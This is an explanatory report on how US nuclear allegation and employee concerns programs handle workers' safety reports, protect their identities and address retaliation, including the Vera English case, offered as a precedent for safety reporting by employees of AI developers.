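# Nuclear allegation programs and employee concerns programs as precedents for AI safety reporting

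## Who oversees nuclear sites and where a worker can take a safety concern

People at American nuclear sites can formally report safety problems through allegation programs and employee concerns programs. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), runs the allegation program. NRC staff receive reports from workers and the public and decide how to follow them up. The NRC defines an allegation as a claim of impropriety or inadequacy in the activities it regulates whose validity has not been established. Employers run employee concerns programs so that workers can raise safety concerns outside the line of management and have someone investigate them. Both kinds of program rely on the fact that people who operate and repair a reactor every day notice things that a visiting inspector may miss. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Allegations* calls these workers' knowledge and experience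 "the first line of defense against accidents".

AI companies present a similar problem. Employees of a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, know what internal tests showed, which safeguards failed and how long the company allowed for checking, while outsiders mostly do not. But nobody in the United States needs a licence to train or release an AI model, so no agency can back up an employee's report by threatening the company's licence. The nuclear system is therefore a useful precedent only to the extent that its parts can be separated, since some may depend on the regulator's power over a licence and others may work without it.

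### The regulator and the licence

The NRC oversees the civilian use of nuclear materials. Its main tasks are issuing licences, inspecting, making and enforcing regulations, and planning for incidents (NRC news release, 2026). A licence is the agency's conditional permission to run a reactor or use nuclear material, and the company that holds it is the licensee. A power company cannot lawfully run a commercial reactor without a licence, and it must design, build and operate the plant to the NRC's regulations. Changes to an individual plant can also need the agency's approval, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Oversight of Nuclear Power Plants*.

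The licensee has primary responsibility for safety. The NRC checks the licensee's work but does not run the plant. This is why the agency encourages workers to take concerns to their employer first, and why it may ask the employer to look into a concern that reaches the agency.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives the NRC authority to inspect power plants. When inspectors or investigators find a violation, the agency can choose among the sanctions described in its *Enforcement Program Overview*. The mildest is a notice of violation, which identifies the requirement and how the licensee broke it. The licensee must normally reply in writing. The next is a civil penalty, a fine usually set at zero, a base amount or twice the base amount. Finally, the agency can issue an order, which may change, suspend or revoke the licence or require the company to stop a particular practice. If an order suspends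 a reactor's authority to operate, the reactor must shut down.

The Commission can issue an order over a public health or safety issue even if no violation has occurred. This matters for safety reporting because a worker may spot a danger that no rule covers. Licensees normally have 30 days to request a hearing before an order takes effect, but the agency can make it effective immediately when public health, safety or the public interest requires it. A licensee that loses the hearing can take the case to the court of appeals.

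In practice the NRC rarely needs to go so far. Most violations fall into its lowest formal categories, and if the licensee meets certain criteria, the agency records them in an inspection report without sending a notice. Licensees must correct even violations too minor for that treatment. A worker's valid concern is therefore more likely to lead to a repair than a fine. When setting fines, the NRC considers whether the licensee deserves credit for identifying the problem and whether it corrected the problem promptly and thoroughly. This gives companies a financial reason, as well as a safety one, to want their employees to find problems before the government does.

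### Resident inspectors

The NRC also has employees based at nuclear sites, called resident inspectors. The agency began placing them at plants as a trial in 1974, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*, and made the practice standard later that decade. Every operating plant has at least two. In December 2022 the NRC put the total at about 150, including inspectors at fuel production facilities and at reactors under construction.

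Resident inspectors visit control rooms, read operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and check the plant's records of problems and fixes. They also talk to employees about safety and receive their allegations, so a worker with a concern may already have met the government official who can take it. To limit the risks of this familiarity, the NRC allows an inspector to stay at one plant for no more than seven years. Inspectors must also disclose existing relationships with plant personnel and should avoid social activities that involve them.

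On March 25, 2026, the Commission voted for a leaner oversight process. Combined with savings from 2025 and proposed changes to security inspections, it cuts the hours spent on baseline (routine) inspections by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The agency argues that plants have performed better since the current process began in 2000, and that inspections in several areas took many hours and yielded few findings. In a CNN report written before the vote, *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* (Nilsen, 2026), critics saw a move towards self-policing. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, pointed to the Fukushima accident in Japan, where the operator's "self-inspections" had overlooked safety problems. An NRC staff member told CNN that inspectors had made significant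 safety findings that the plants themselves had missed.

*Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the agency also had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, most of it through voluntary retirement. The Commission still kept two resident inspectors at each plant. But if inspectors catch problems that operators miss, fewer inspection hours leave more for workers to report, and the agency has fewer people to handle their reports.

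### Sites without an NRC licence

The NRC does not oversee all nuclear work in the United States. The Department of Energy owns the sites where the government makes and maintains nuclear weapons, and those where it is cleaning up waste from earlier production. Contractors run most of these sites day to day. The NRC does not license most of this work, and the department is the main safety authority as well as the owner and customer.

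Workers at these sites have a different and larger set of options. The Department of Energy's *Reporting Worker Safety and Health Concerns* lists eight programs, each with its own legal basis and rules about who can use it. The department's employee concerns program is open to federal and contractor employees and takes concerns about the environment, safety, health, management and other matters. A contractor's employee can also ask the department's Office of Enforcement to investigate a suspected breach of its worker safety rules. If the contractor retaliates, the employee may have to choose among the department's Office of Hearings and Appeals, its inspector general and the Department of Labor. These sites are a useful test case for AI because their reporting channels operate without a separate regulator that licenses the contractor.

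### The routes open to one worker

Suppose a technician at a licensed power plant notices that a valve in a backup cooling system closes more slowly than it should. In its notice to workers, the NRC advises them to report safety concerns to their supervisor immediately, but makes clear that they may go directly to the agency. Her supervisor can send someone to look at the valve that day, but may also have a maintenance deadline to meet. According to the NRC's *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005), that kind of pressure can make managers less receptive to bad news.

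The technician can also enter the problem in the corrective action program, the plant's system for recording, ranking and fixing faults. The NRC recommends that staff first consider whether the equipment can still do its job and whether the company must notify the regulator. For a serious fault, they should also look for the root cause and check how far the problem extends. A written entry is harder to forget than a conversation, and resident inspectors read these records. But the company still decides how urgently the valve needs fixing. If the technician's complaint is that her managers routinely play down such faults, another entry in their system may not help much.

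An employee concerns program lets a worker raise a safety concern with someone other than her own managers, with some protection for her identity. The NRC advises offering hotlines, drop boxes and walk-in visits, and putting the office where workers can reach it without everyone seeing them go in. Concerns raised there should get the same safety review as any other, and senior managers should hear regularly about the results. Duke Energy's *Nuclear Safety Concerns* describes the large operator's program as independent and confidential, and lists it alongside managers, an ethics line and the NRC as places to take a concern. Independent here means outside the worker's own chain of command. The company still owns the program, and the program's staff cannot cite the company for a violation or take action against its licence.

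An employee concerns program is one way for a company to maintain what the NRC calls a safety conscious work environment. The NRC's *Safety Conscious Work Environment* defines this as one where the employer encourages employees to raise safety concerns, reviews those concerns promptly, ranks them by potential significance, resolves them and reports back to the person who raised them, so a plant with a well-advertised hotline but no follow-up would not meet the definition.

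The NRC expects all licensees and their contractors to maintain such an environment, but no regulation requires it, although regulations do forbid retaliation. In its 2005 guidance, the agency accepts that an employee concerns program may be impractical for a small company, and in 2004 it turned down a petition for a rule on training managers in the subject. Much of the employer's side of the system is therefore voluntary on paper. But nuclear companies follow this voluntary advice while overseen by an agency that can fine them or shut them down. Their record alone therefore cannot show how well the same arrangements would work for a company with no such regulator, even if they look easy to copy in an industry without licences.

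If the technician does not trust the company, or does not like its answer, she can take her concern about the valve to the NRC. The NRC tells workers that they may do this at any time, without trying the internal routes first. According to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Allegation Program*, any NRC employee can receive the concern, and she does not have to give her name, although the agency prefers to have it so that staff can ask questions and report back. The NRC did say in its 1996 policy statement that workers who approach it should normally have told their employer as well. It removed stronger draft wording about a duty to inform the employer after commenters suggested that the wording might deter people who feared retaliation.

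Unlike an internal office, the NRC can send an inspector to the valve and compel the company to act on what the inspector finds. It does not handle ordinary industrial safety, utility rates or most disputes about pay, and it refers matters outside its jurisdiction to the appropriate federal or state body. The NRC also might not examine the valve itself. Agency staff may instead ask the licensee to evaluate a technical concern, leaving out the worker's name and trying to warn her beforehand. If her complaint is about the conduct of NRC employees, the NRC's *Allegations* directs her to the agency's inspector general instead of the allegation program.

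A worker can also take a concern to Congress or the press. Members of Congress can question the commissioners in public and demand documents, and a newspaper can make a neglected problem harder to ignore. Neither can inspect the plant with the NRC's authority or issue an order to the licensee, so both work mainly by putting pressure on those who can. Testifying before Congress about the nuclear safety statutes is a protected activity, so the employer may not punish a worker for it. Conversations with reporters are not on the NRC's list of protected activities, although the list is not exhaustive. If the technician tells a reporter that she went to the NRC, the agency may also confirm her identity and her concerns when others ask about the case.

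### The safety claim and the retaliation claim

Now suppose the company dismisses the technician a month after she reports the valve. Whether the valve is faulty and whether the company dismissed her for reporting it are separate questions. The dismissal may be unlawful even if the valve turns out to be sound, and a dangerous valve doesn't rule out an unrelated reason for dismissing her.

The NRC can examine the valve. It can also investigate the dismissal, which it calls a discrimination concern, and penalize the company if it finds retaliation. It cannot give the technician her job back or award her lost wages. To seek those, she must file a complaint with the Department of Labor's Occupational Safety and Health Administration under Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act, the federal law that protects nuclear whistleblowers. She has 180 days to file, and reporting the valve to the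 NRC does not count as filing. The Department of Labor has no part in deciding whether the reactor is safe.

The NRC can often investigate her safety claim without revealing her name, because an engineer can measure how fast a valve closes without knowing who complained about it. Investigating the retaliation claim requires naming her to the company, so the NRC will normally not pursue that claim if she asks it to keep her name confidential.

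## How the NRC handles an allegation, from first contact to closure

NRC staff handle allegations under *Management of Allegations* (2024), an internal procedure also called Management Directive 8.8. It sets deadlines for the early steps, lists who must take part in decisions and limits who may learn the alleger's identity. Managers decide how deeply to look into each claim.

The NRC has had approved procedures for handling allegations since December 1982. In *Office Letter No. 1003, Revision 1*, his instructions to the NRC reactor office he directed, Murley (1990) already described a coordinator, a review board and letters to the alleger. An organization could copy most of this without any power over a licence. The steps that involve the plant itself are harder to copy, because they depend on the NRC's legal right to inspect and the licensee's need for its permission to operate.

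### Receiving the report

The NRC sets no threshold for accepting an allegation. A worker does not need to have proof or know which rule the company broke, and her concern need not involve a violation. For example, staff will accept a complaint that managers discourage people from raising problems, even though the agency cannot issue a notice of violation for the lack of a safety conscious work environment. The NRC's *Allegation Manual* (2016), a more detailed guide for staff, has separate instructions for vague concerns and for cases where several people report the same thing.

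The definition of an allegation excludes some subjects. A fault already in the plant's corrective action program becomes an allegation only when someone can explain why the company has mishandled it or is going to. An employee who describes a fault to an inspector as part of her job is not making an allegation either, unless she is dissatisfied with the company's response or the matter involves wrongdoing. Without these exclusions, the allegation program would fill up with faults that the company was already fixing.

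The NRC can receive allegations in person, by telephone, by email or on paper. Any employee may receive one, so the agency trains all new staff in the process, normally within 30 days of starting. Staff may also recognize an allegation in a news report or social media post, and the person who made it then counts as an alleger even if they never contacted the agency.

NRC staff do not accept information off the record. If a caller offers information on those terms, staff must explain that the agency receives all information officially and acts on it. This may deter a worker who only wants to talk to an official informally before deciding what to do. But an official who promised to keep quiet about a dangerous fault would have to either break the promise or ignore the fault.

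A worker can remain anonymous. If she withholds her name but her number appears on the phone, the NRC employee who answers records the number, tells her so and asks whether the agency may use it if public safety depends on reaching her. This could unsettle a caller who thought she was anonymous, and staff must report any sign that the practice is harming the program. An anonymous caller who wants to ask about progress later can agree with staff on a code number or phrase to prove she made the report.

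Some allegers give their names but want no further contact. Staff tell them that they would lose, among other things, the chance to clear up misunderstandings and comment on the agency's conclusions. If they still want no contact, staff respect that and send no letters, but may contact them again if the agency needs more information to protect the public.

Whoever receives the allegation writes it down, informs a supervisor and should send it to an allegation coordinator within five calendar days. The coordinator is the office's point of contact for allegations and tracks each one until it closes. The coordinator gives the allegation a number, enters it in a database that contains no names and opens a file that staff can find only by that number. The *Allegation Manual* prohibits keeping a separate list that matches numbers to names.

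Staff generally do not test the claim or discuss it with the licensee until the review board has met. The delay keeps inspectors from alerting the wrong manager with their questions, but it can leave a valid concern unexamined for several weeks. The supervisor and the coordinator therefore first check for an overriding safety issue, which the NRC defines as an actual or potential threat to public health, safety or security that is immediate, significant or both. If they find one, managers can act and alert the licensee before the board meets, and the board reviews what they did as soon as practicable.

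### The review board

An Allegation Review Board has at least three members: a senior manager who chairs it and makes the final decision, the allegation coordinator, and another responsible person from the office handling the case. If the allegation involves wrongdoing or retaliation, an investigator and an agency lawyer should also attend, and either one who is absent must review the decisions afterwards. Members generally do not use the alleger's name in meetings, according to the NRC's backgrounder for the public.

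The first meeting normally takes place within 30 calendar days after the agency receives the allegation, or as soon as possible for an overriding safety issue. The coordinator's office should also send an acknowledgment letter within 30 days if it knows who the alleger is. The letter restates her concerns, explains how far the agency can protect her identity, and tells her if staff are considering asking the licensee for information. In 1990, Murley wanted the equivalent letter to let the alleger correct the staff's account of her concern, because engineers may otherwise spend months investigating a concern she did not raise.

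The rules used to require the board to meet sooner. Murley gave employees five workdays to pass on an allegation, and the board had to meet within ten workdays of its chair hearing about it, for a total of about three weeks.

An allegation may contain several concerns, and the board considers the safety significance of each one separately. The NRC gives the board no numbered scale for this, and it uses formal priorities of high, normal and low only for investigations of wrongdoing or retaliation. Members judge how serious each concern would be for safety and set the follow-up and expected completion date accordingly, so two boards could rate the same faulty valve differently. As a partial safeguard, the board must record the basis for its decisions in writing, and the agency's allegation advisor, who oversees the program nationally, assesses each regional office's work every two years.

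The board can use one or more methods to check a concern. It can send an inspector to examine equipment or watch work, or ask agency engineers for a technical review. A regional office that lacks the necessary expertise can seek help from headquarters through a technical assistance request. Specialists there must agree to take it on, and the office must tell them that the request involves an allegation so that they know about the deadlines. The board can also ask the Office of Investigations to look into suspected wrongdoing or retaliation, use the results of another agency's inquiry, or send the licensee a request for information.

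The Office of Investigations and the Office of Enforcement, which ran the allegation program, are no longer separate offices. The NRC began a large reorganization around July 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC reviews first 100 days after reorganization* (2026). Under the NRC's plan, the investigators became a division of a new Office of the Chief Nuclear Reactor Inspector. The enforcement staff moved either to that office or to the one that oversees nuclear materials, according to *NRC Reorganization Aligns Staff to Changes in Commission's Strategic Direction* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

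Nilsen reported that a separate enforcement office was among the reforms that followed the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The NRC acknowledged that breaking up the office might lose some of the efficiency of centralization, but expected inspectors and enforcement staff to work together more closely. The roles in the 2024 procedure can continue after the change of offices, but it may be harder to keep some distance between the people who inspect a plant and those who investigate what the inspectors missed.

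If an allegation is still open after six months, the board meets again, and then about every four months. It can skip these reviews when only an investigation or a Labor Department case remains and no technical question is open. It should also meet whenever new information changes the safety significance of a concern. The NRC aims to finish within six months unless an allegation is complex or involves wrongdoing or retaliation, so the first scheduled review of an ordinary case comes just as the case passes that target.

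An allegation can also affect a pending licence. If a claim bears on a finding that staff must make before granting the licence, they must consider how likely the claim is to be true and whether they can make the finding anyway. For claims they do not expect to settle before the licensing decision, they prepare a safety assessment and recommend whether to delay or restrict the licence. This gives the applicant a strong incentive to resolve a worker's concern before the decision. A company that needs no permission to start operating would not have that incentive, however good its regulator's procedure for receiving reports.

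### Asking the licensee to investigate

The NRC tells its employees to request information from the licensee whenever possible and appropriate, because the licensee has the equipment, the records and the staff. In these requests, the NRC asks the licensee to look into the concern and report in writing. Whether the NRC should send workers' reports back to the licensee is disputed, as the Peach Bottom case later showed.

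Staff generally rule out a request if any of these conditions applies:

- They cannot give the company enough detail without revealing who the alleger is, unless she does not object and understands the risk.
- The company could use what it learned to compromise an investigation or inspection.
- The allegation is against senior managers, or against the people who would normally receive the request, so the company is unlikely to conduct an independent and effective evaluation.
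- The information came from a federal or state agency that does not want the NRC to share it with the company.

Even if none of these applies, the board should consider whether an NRC inspection would be better than a request to the company, how well the company has answered earlier requests, and what the alleger thinks of sending one. She can object when staff tell her about a planned request, but outside the listed cases the board must weigh her objection but doesn't have to follow it.

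If there is an overriding safety issue, staff will normally telephone the licensee and confirm the concern in writing, even if one of the four conditions applies. They try to tell the alleger but do not wait for her response. Operators need to know at once if a safety system may fail, so the agency accepts that the call may expose the worker or damage an investigation.

The NRC also sets standards for the company's inquiry. Before starting, the company should talk to the NRC to confirm that both understand the concern the same way. The NRC asks for qualified reviewers who are independent of the matter, and the company must describe in its reply how it met those expectations. If the company interviews workers or checks a sample of valves, it should justify how many it chose and explain its choice of interview questions. It should also point out any possible violation it finds.

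NRC staff then have to verify part of the company's answer by other means. They can check that the procedures and calculations it cites exist and apply to the problem, compare the answer with recent inspection results, ask more questions, or carry out their own inspection. If the company's review was not thorough, they can ask for another or take over the inquiry.

A company has an interest in finding that nothing is wrong, but it is less likely to send a careless or misleading answer to an agency whose inspectors can check the same equipment. An outside body without that right of access could still demand independent reviewers and a good sample, but it would have to take much more of the result on trust.

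### Protecting the alleger's identity

The NRC shares an alleger's name internally only with staff who need it for their work. Where practical, staff remove the name from documents before passing them on. Resident inspectors hear about open allegations at their plant so that they can recognize relevant facts on their rounds, but they do not learn who made an allegation if someone else is evaluating it.

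The NRC will neither confirm nor deny to outsiders that a particular person is an alleger. An inspection report can also describe a slow valve without revealing that anyone complained about it, and staff need approval from a regional administrator or headquarters office director before they tell a licensee that an inspection stems from an allegation. On very rare occasions, the board may decide to make public that an allegation led to an inspection, for instance to encourage other workers to come forward. It discusses this with the alleger first and should not normally proceed if she objects.

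Regular inspections make this secrecy more credible. Inspectors watch tests and check valves at every plant whether or not anyone has complained, so one more valve check need not attract attention. If officials came only in response to reports, the company would know from each visit that someone had made one. A regulator without a continuing presence on site could adopt the same confidentiality rule, but its visits could still expose the people who reported.

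The protection has limits, and staff must explain them to the alleger. The NRC may have to disclose her identity to deal with an overriding safety issue, pursue a wrongdoing investigation or support a hearing on an enforcement matter. A court or an NRC judge can order disclosure. Congress or another government agency may need the information, and the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records, may require its release. Staff normally remove the alleger's name and other identifying details from documents released under that act. An alleger can also lose the protection by going public.

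If the alleger has not agreed, staff normally need a senior official's approval to disclose her name for one of these reasons, but investigators in a wrongdoing case can disclose it at their own discretion. The agency should then tell her that it has disclosed her name.

Most allegers accept these terms. If someone refuses to give details for fear of exposure, the NRC can offer confidential source status, normally through a signed agreement. It does not offer this routinely, and ordinarily refuses it to people willing to talk without it. Staff may use plain envelopes, private return addresses and rental cars to keep a confidential source's neighbours or colleagues from noticing her contact with a government official.

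The confidentiality agreement makes disclosure harder to authorize but doesn't guarantee secrecy. Without an agreement, an office director can approve releasing an alleger's name when there is an overriding safety issue. For a confidential source, staff must consult the agency's chief executive, the Executive Director for Operations, and take the question to the commissioners if the source objects or staff cannot reach her. If a court orders the NRC to name her, the agency will try to limit how widely the name spreads. Investigators working with the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency may share her identity without asking her.

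Only the commissioners, the executive director or the head of investigations can revoke confidential source status, depending on who granted it. They should do so only in extreme cases, such as when the source deliberately gave false information. If the NRC knows how to contact a worker who turns down the status and still withholds relevant details, it may consider a subpoena to obtain them, which a purely voluntary reporting office could not issue.

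The agency will not grant confidential source status for a retaliation claim, because it cannot investigate the claim without revealing who the worker is. The investigator must establish that the worker engaged in protected activity, such as reporting a fault, and that her employer took an adverse action against her. The investigator must also show that the people responsible for the action knew about her report and that it was at least part of their reason. This means asking a manager, for example, why he demoted her and what he knew about her at the time.

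The NRC also does not treat a third party's claim of retaliation as an allegation. If a worker is demoted after reporting a faulty valve, a colleague can report the valve or complain that people are now afraid to speak up, but cannot bring the retaliation claim for her. The worker, who has the most to lose, therefore decides whether to reveal her identity.

If a worker credibly fears retaliation that has not yet happened, and agrees to let the NRC identify her, the agency can contact senior managers at the company. It tells them that it knows about the concern, explains the consequences of discrimination and says it will monitor the situation. Being identified may then protect her better than anonymity would, because managers would find it hard to claim later that nobody had warned them.

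### Checking the claim and closing the case

Many technical concerns need someone who can judge whether a fault matters. A worker may be right that a valve closes in twelve seconds but not know that the safety analysis allows fifteen, or a company may cite a real calculation that applies to a different valve. NRC engineers and inspectors can check the complaint against the equipment, the plant's records and its licence conditions. If the alleger asks to explain her concern in an interview, staff should make every effort to arrange one, and the agency can pay her travel costs.

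When an allegation involves suspected wrongdoing, technical staff should normally coordinate with the investigators before inspecting anything or giving information to the licensee. An inspector who asks for a test record may alert the person who falsified it. If there is also an overriding safety issue, the investigators explain how an early inspection or a warning to the licensee would affect their case. The office responsible for the allegation then decides whether the danger justifies the harm to the investigation.

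This process relies on experienced people. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost "the very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The NRC can replace a coordinator who tracks files more easily than an engineer who can tell when a licensee's calculation is wrong. If too few such engineers remain, the agency may still meet its deadlines for meetings and letters but rely more on licensees' answers.

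The NRC cannot close an allegation until staff have dealt with every concern in it. They write up how they examined each one and whether they found it valid, and a branch chief must agree with the basis for closing it. If the alleger has the facts right but there is no safety problem or violation, staff should acknowledge that and explain why they did not substantiate the concern. Staff can close a concern for lack of information only if the board and the coordinator agree that there is too little to reach a conclusion.

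The alleger should normally receive a status letter at least every 180 days. The closure letter sets out the facts, the agency's evaluation and its conclusion on each of her concerns. If the licensee investigated, the letter should also describe the company's answer, how NRC staff assessed it and what they did to verify it. She can therefore see whether anyone outside the company checked the valve. The letter may disclose far less about security concerns, because some details could help an attacker. If the alleger is anonymous or wants no letters, staff put the explanation in the file instead.

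After an investigation into wrongdoing or retaliation, the alleger receives a short summary and can request the full report under the Freedom of Information Act. If the NRC is planning enforcement action, it normally cannot tell her the result until it has informed the licensee. The managers she accused may therefore learn that her claim was true before she does.

If she thinks the answer is wrong or incomplete, she can write back. Staff compare her objections with the closure letter, and the board must meet again to discuss them with senior management. The agency should normally respond within 30 days, though it may take longer if she raises new concerns. The same agency, and possibly some of the same people, carry out this second review. The procedure doesn't let her appeal the engineering judgment to an outside body.

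### An invented case with three concerns

In this invented case, a technician at a licensed reactor notices that a colleague recorded a closing time for a safety valve on a day when nobody tested it. She complains to her supervisor. On January 12 the company demotes her. On February 1 she calls the NRC, gives her name, and reports both the test record and the demotion.

The employee who takes the technician's call has until February 6 to send a written account to the allegation coordinator. The coordinator identifies a technical concern (whether the valve works), a wrongdoing concern (whether someone deliberately falsified the record), and a retaliation concern (whether the company demoted the technician for complaining). A second valve on the same pipe recently passed a test that the technician does not dispute, so the coordinator and her managers see no overriding safety issue. The board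 meets on February 24, with an investigator and a lawyer present, and the acknowledgment letter goes out two days later. Both steps are within the 30-day period, which ends on March 3.

The board decides against sending the company a request for information about the technical concern, because it would warn the company about the missing test, which few people other than the technician could have known about. The board assigns the resident inspector instead. He agrees the timing with the investigators and watches the next scheduled test on March 18. The valve closes too slowly. The company repairs it, and it passes a second test on March 25. The inspection report describes the fault without mentioning an allegation, and on April 15 the branch chief agrees that staff have substantiated the technical concern. If both valves had failed, managers might have declared an overriding safety issue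 and discussed the allegation with the company immediately, despite the risk to the investigation.

The wrongdoing concern takes longer to resolve. The valve's condition neither proves nor excuses a false record. Staff draft a notice of violation to show investigators which requirement the colleague may have deliberately broken. The board gives the case high priority, and investigators open it on March 2. They have a 90-day evaluation phase, ending May 31, to decide whether the evidence justifies going further. They interview the technician in April and send the transcript to the coordinator so that staff can check it for new concerns. Entry records then show that the colleague was not in the building at the time of the supposed test, and the investigation continues.

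On October 30 the investigators conclude that he falsified the record deliberately. They inform the Justice Department, which decides not to prosecute. If the Justice Department had accepted the case, the NRC would generally have suspended its own work. On December 10 the NRC notifies the company that it is considering enforcement action, and can then tell the technician what the investigators found.

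The NRC handles the retaliation concern separately from the start. The technician's account covers all four elements an investigator would need to establish, so the NRC offers her mediation with the company in its acknowledgment letter. It also warns her that mediation does not extend the Labor Department's 180-day deadline for complaints, which falls on July 11. The company refuses mediation on March 20. The coordinator asks whether she wants the NRC to investigate even though it will have to name her to the company. She agrees, and the investigation opens on April 6. She files her complaint with the Labor Department on May 4.

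In late July she receives a status letter. The allegation turns six months old on August 1, but the board does not have to meet because no technical question remains open. On January 22 the investigators report that they could not substantiate retaliation. The company produced a reorganization plan, dated before her complaint, that abolished her old position.

In its closure letter of February 5, the NRC tells the technician that she was right about the valve and the false record, but that it did not substantiate her retaliation claim. On February 20 she replies that the original plan did not include her position, and encloses an earlier copy. The board must now meet again, and the NRC should normally answer her by March 22.

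## Protection from retaliation: the case of Vera English and the rules today

In 1978 Congress added Section 210 to the Energy Reorganization Act, making it illegal for nuclear employers to punish workers who reported safety violations. Vera English, a laboratory technician at General Electric's nuclear fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, filed a complaint under this law after she lost her job in 1984. A Department of Labor judge agreed that GE had broken the law, but she got nothing under it because she had filed too late. She then sued GE under state law, and the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether she could do so in *English v. General Electric Co.* (1990).

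### What English reported and how she lost her job

English's lawyer told the U.S. Supreme Court that she tested material for nuclear fuel rods to assure its quality. *Vera M. English, Plaintiff-appellant, v. General Electric Company, Defendant-appellee* (1992), a later ruling by the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit, gives the fullest account of her dispute with GE. In December 1983 she took concerns about safety and quality control to Eugene Lees, the plant's quality assurance manager, and to the manager of her laboratory. Lees did not accept the documents she offered. The laboratory manager acted on one of her concerns, the improper use of computer passwords. She asked to see the head of the plant, James Long, but he did not attend the meeting that Lees scheduled for January. English ended the meeting when Lees refused to let her record it or bring a witness.

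In February 1984 Lees gave English a week to hand over all her evidence and warned that she could lose her job if she refused. She gave him a written list of allegations on February 24. He told her not to gather information that might lead to more allegations. That month she also complained to the NRC. One of her complaints was that colleagues did not clean up radioactive spills.

In the second week of March, English found uranium powder and stains from a uranium solution at her work station. For four days she cleaned up what others had left. On the shift that began on March 9, she left some stains on the side of a table uncleaned and marked them with red tape to prove that the plant's safety inspectors were missing contamination. When she told her supervisor two days later, the stains were still there. GE then stopped work while it inspected and cleaned the laboratory.

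On March 16 GE removed her from the laboratory. Its letter listed five offences, including deliberately contaminating the table. The company gave her a desk in the aisle of an office building and on some days no work to do. She appealed to a panel of three managers that included Lees and Long. The panel dropped every charge except one, that she had knowingly failed to clean up a spill. On May 15 Long told her that she could not return to areas with nuclear material and had until July 30 to find another position at the plant. She checked the job postings regularly but found nothing she was qualified for, and her employment ended.

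The table gave GE a reason to discipline her that was separate from her complaints. Section 210 did not protect workers who deliberately caused a safety violation, and the current law has the same exclusion. The Labor Department's judge found that English had not deliberately committed a violation as the law defined it, but she had to argue the point. A worker who leaves a hazard in place to prove it exists takes a risk she would avoid by reporting it in writing instead.

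### The missed deadline

English filed her complaint with the Labor Department on August 24, 1984, according to *Vera M. English, Petitioner v. General Electric Company*, a brief the U.S. Department of Justice later submitted in her support. Labor Department investigators concluded in a letter, now in the NRC's files, that discrimination had been a factor in GE's actions. An administrative law judge at the Labor Department then ruled that GE had violated Section 210 by transferring and discharging her.

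But Section 210 gave workers only 30 days to complain. English filed 25 days after her last day at GE. The Secretary of Labor counted instead from May 15, when GE told her its final decision, and dismissed the complaint as late. By that count, her time had run out on June 14, while she was still working at the plant and looking for another position there. The filing period still starts when the employee receives definite notice of the decision, as the U.S. Department of Labor's *Nuclear and Environmental Whistleblower Digest* explains.

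The law also required the Secretary to decide within 90 days of receiving the complaint, but he took more than two years, until January 1987. The Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal but allowed English to pursue a separate claim that GE had continued to harass her after May 15. In 1989 the administrative law judge recommended dismissing that claim too, also because it was filed too late.

### What the Supreme Court decided

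In March 1987 English sued GE in federal court under North Carolina law for wrongful discharge and intentional infliction of emotional distress. She asked for $1,328,645 in compensation plus punitive damages, according to the U.S. District Court's *English v. General Elec. Co* (1988). The court ruled that North Carolina law did not support her wrongful discharge claim, and she did not appeal that ruling. It also dismissed the emotional distress claim, ruling that the claim conflicted with Section 210 because that section denied protection to deliberate violators, generally did not let the Secretary award punitive damages, and set short deadlines. The Fourth Circuit agreed.

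The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision on June 4, 1990. GE had argued that the federal government alone regulates nuclear safety, so states could not provide remedies for nuclear whistleblowers. The justices accepted that this federal power excludes some state laws, but only those with a "direct and substantial effect" on decisions about radiological safety. They recognized that making retaliation more expensive might push a company to change its safety policies, but thought the effect was too remote. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Court had allowed punitive damages under state law over an escape of plutonium. The justices reasoned that it would be odd to allow that claim but prohibit one over retaliation.

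The Court also rejected the three supposed conflicts. The exclusion for deliberate violators applied only to the federal remedy, and the administrative law judge had found that English was not a deliberate violator. Congress had not forbidden punitive damages under state law by leaving them out of most Section 210 cases. The justices gave more weight to the argument about deadlines, which was that workers with a state remedy might skip the federal complaint and leave regulators unaware of a safety problem. But many workers suffer retaliation because they have already gone to a federal agency, so the government would often know about the problem.

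The ruling gave nuclear workers a chance at punitive damages, which the Los Angeles Times' *Whistle-Blowers Still Can Sue, Justices Rule* described as often the most lucrative part of a successful state lawsuit. English gained little from it. To win her claim for emotional distress, she had to show that GE's conduct went "beyond all possible bounds of decency". Under North Carolina law, even an unlawful dismissal does not meet that standard by itself. The trial court ruled for GE without a trial, and the Fourth Circuit affirmed that decision in 1992.

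The appeals court also agreed that GE did not have to hand over records of how it had disciplined other employees. English believed the records would show that GE had punished her more severely than others who broke safety rules. The judges considered the comparison irrelevant to whether GE had behaved outrageously, though the trial court had suggested that the records might matter in a discrimination case. An emotional distress claim was therefore a poor substitute for the federal claim she had lost, in which the central question would have been why GE punished her.

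### Section 211 today

In the Energy Policy Act of 1992, Congress rewrote the federal protection and renumbered it as Section 211. In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress added the right to go to federal court.

| | When English complained | Now | Year of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for a complaint to the Labor Department | 30 days | 180 days | 1992 |
| Reports made only to the employer | Not mentioned | Expressly protected | 1992 |
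| What the worker must prove | No standard in the statute | The report was a contributing factor | 1992 |
| What the employer must prove in its defence | No standard in the statute | By clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway | 1992 |
| Reinstatement before the final decision | No provision | Required once a judge recommends ruling for the worker | 1992 |
| New hearing of the claim in federal court | No provision | Available if the department has not decided within a year | 2005 |

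The U.S. Department of Labor's *Guinn v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (1996) confirms that the filing deadline changed from 30 to 180 days. English's complaint would have met the longer deadline, since she would have had until November 11, 1984. She could also have taken her claim to federal court in August 1985 instead of waiting until 1987 for the Secretary's decision.

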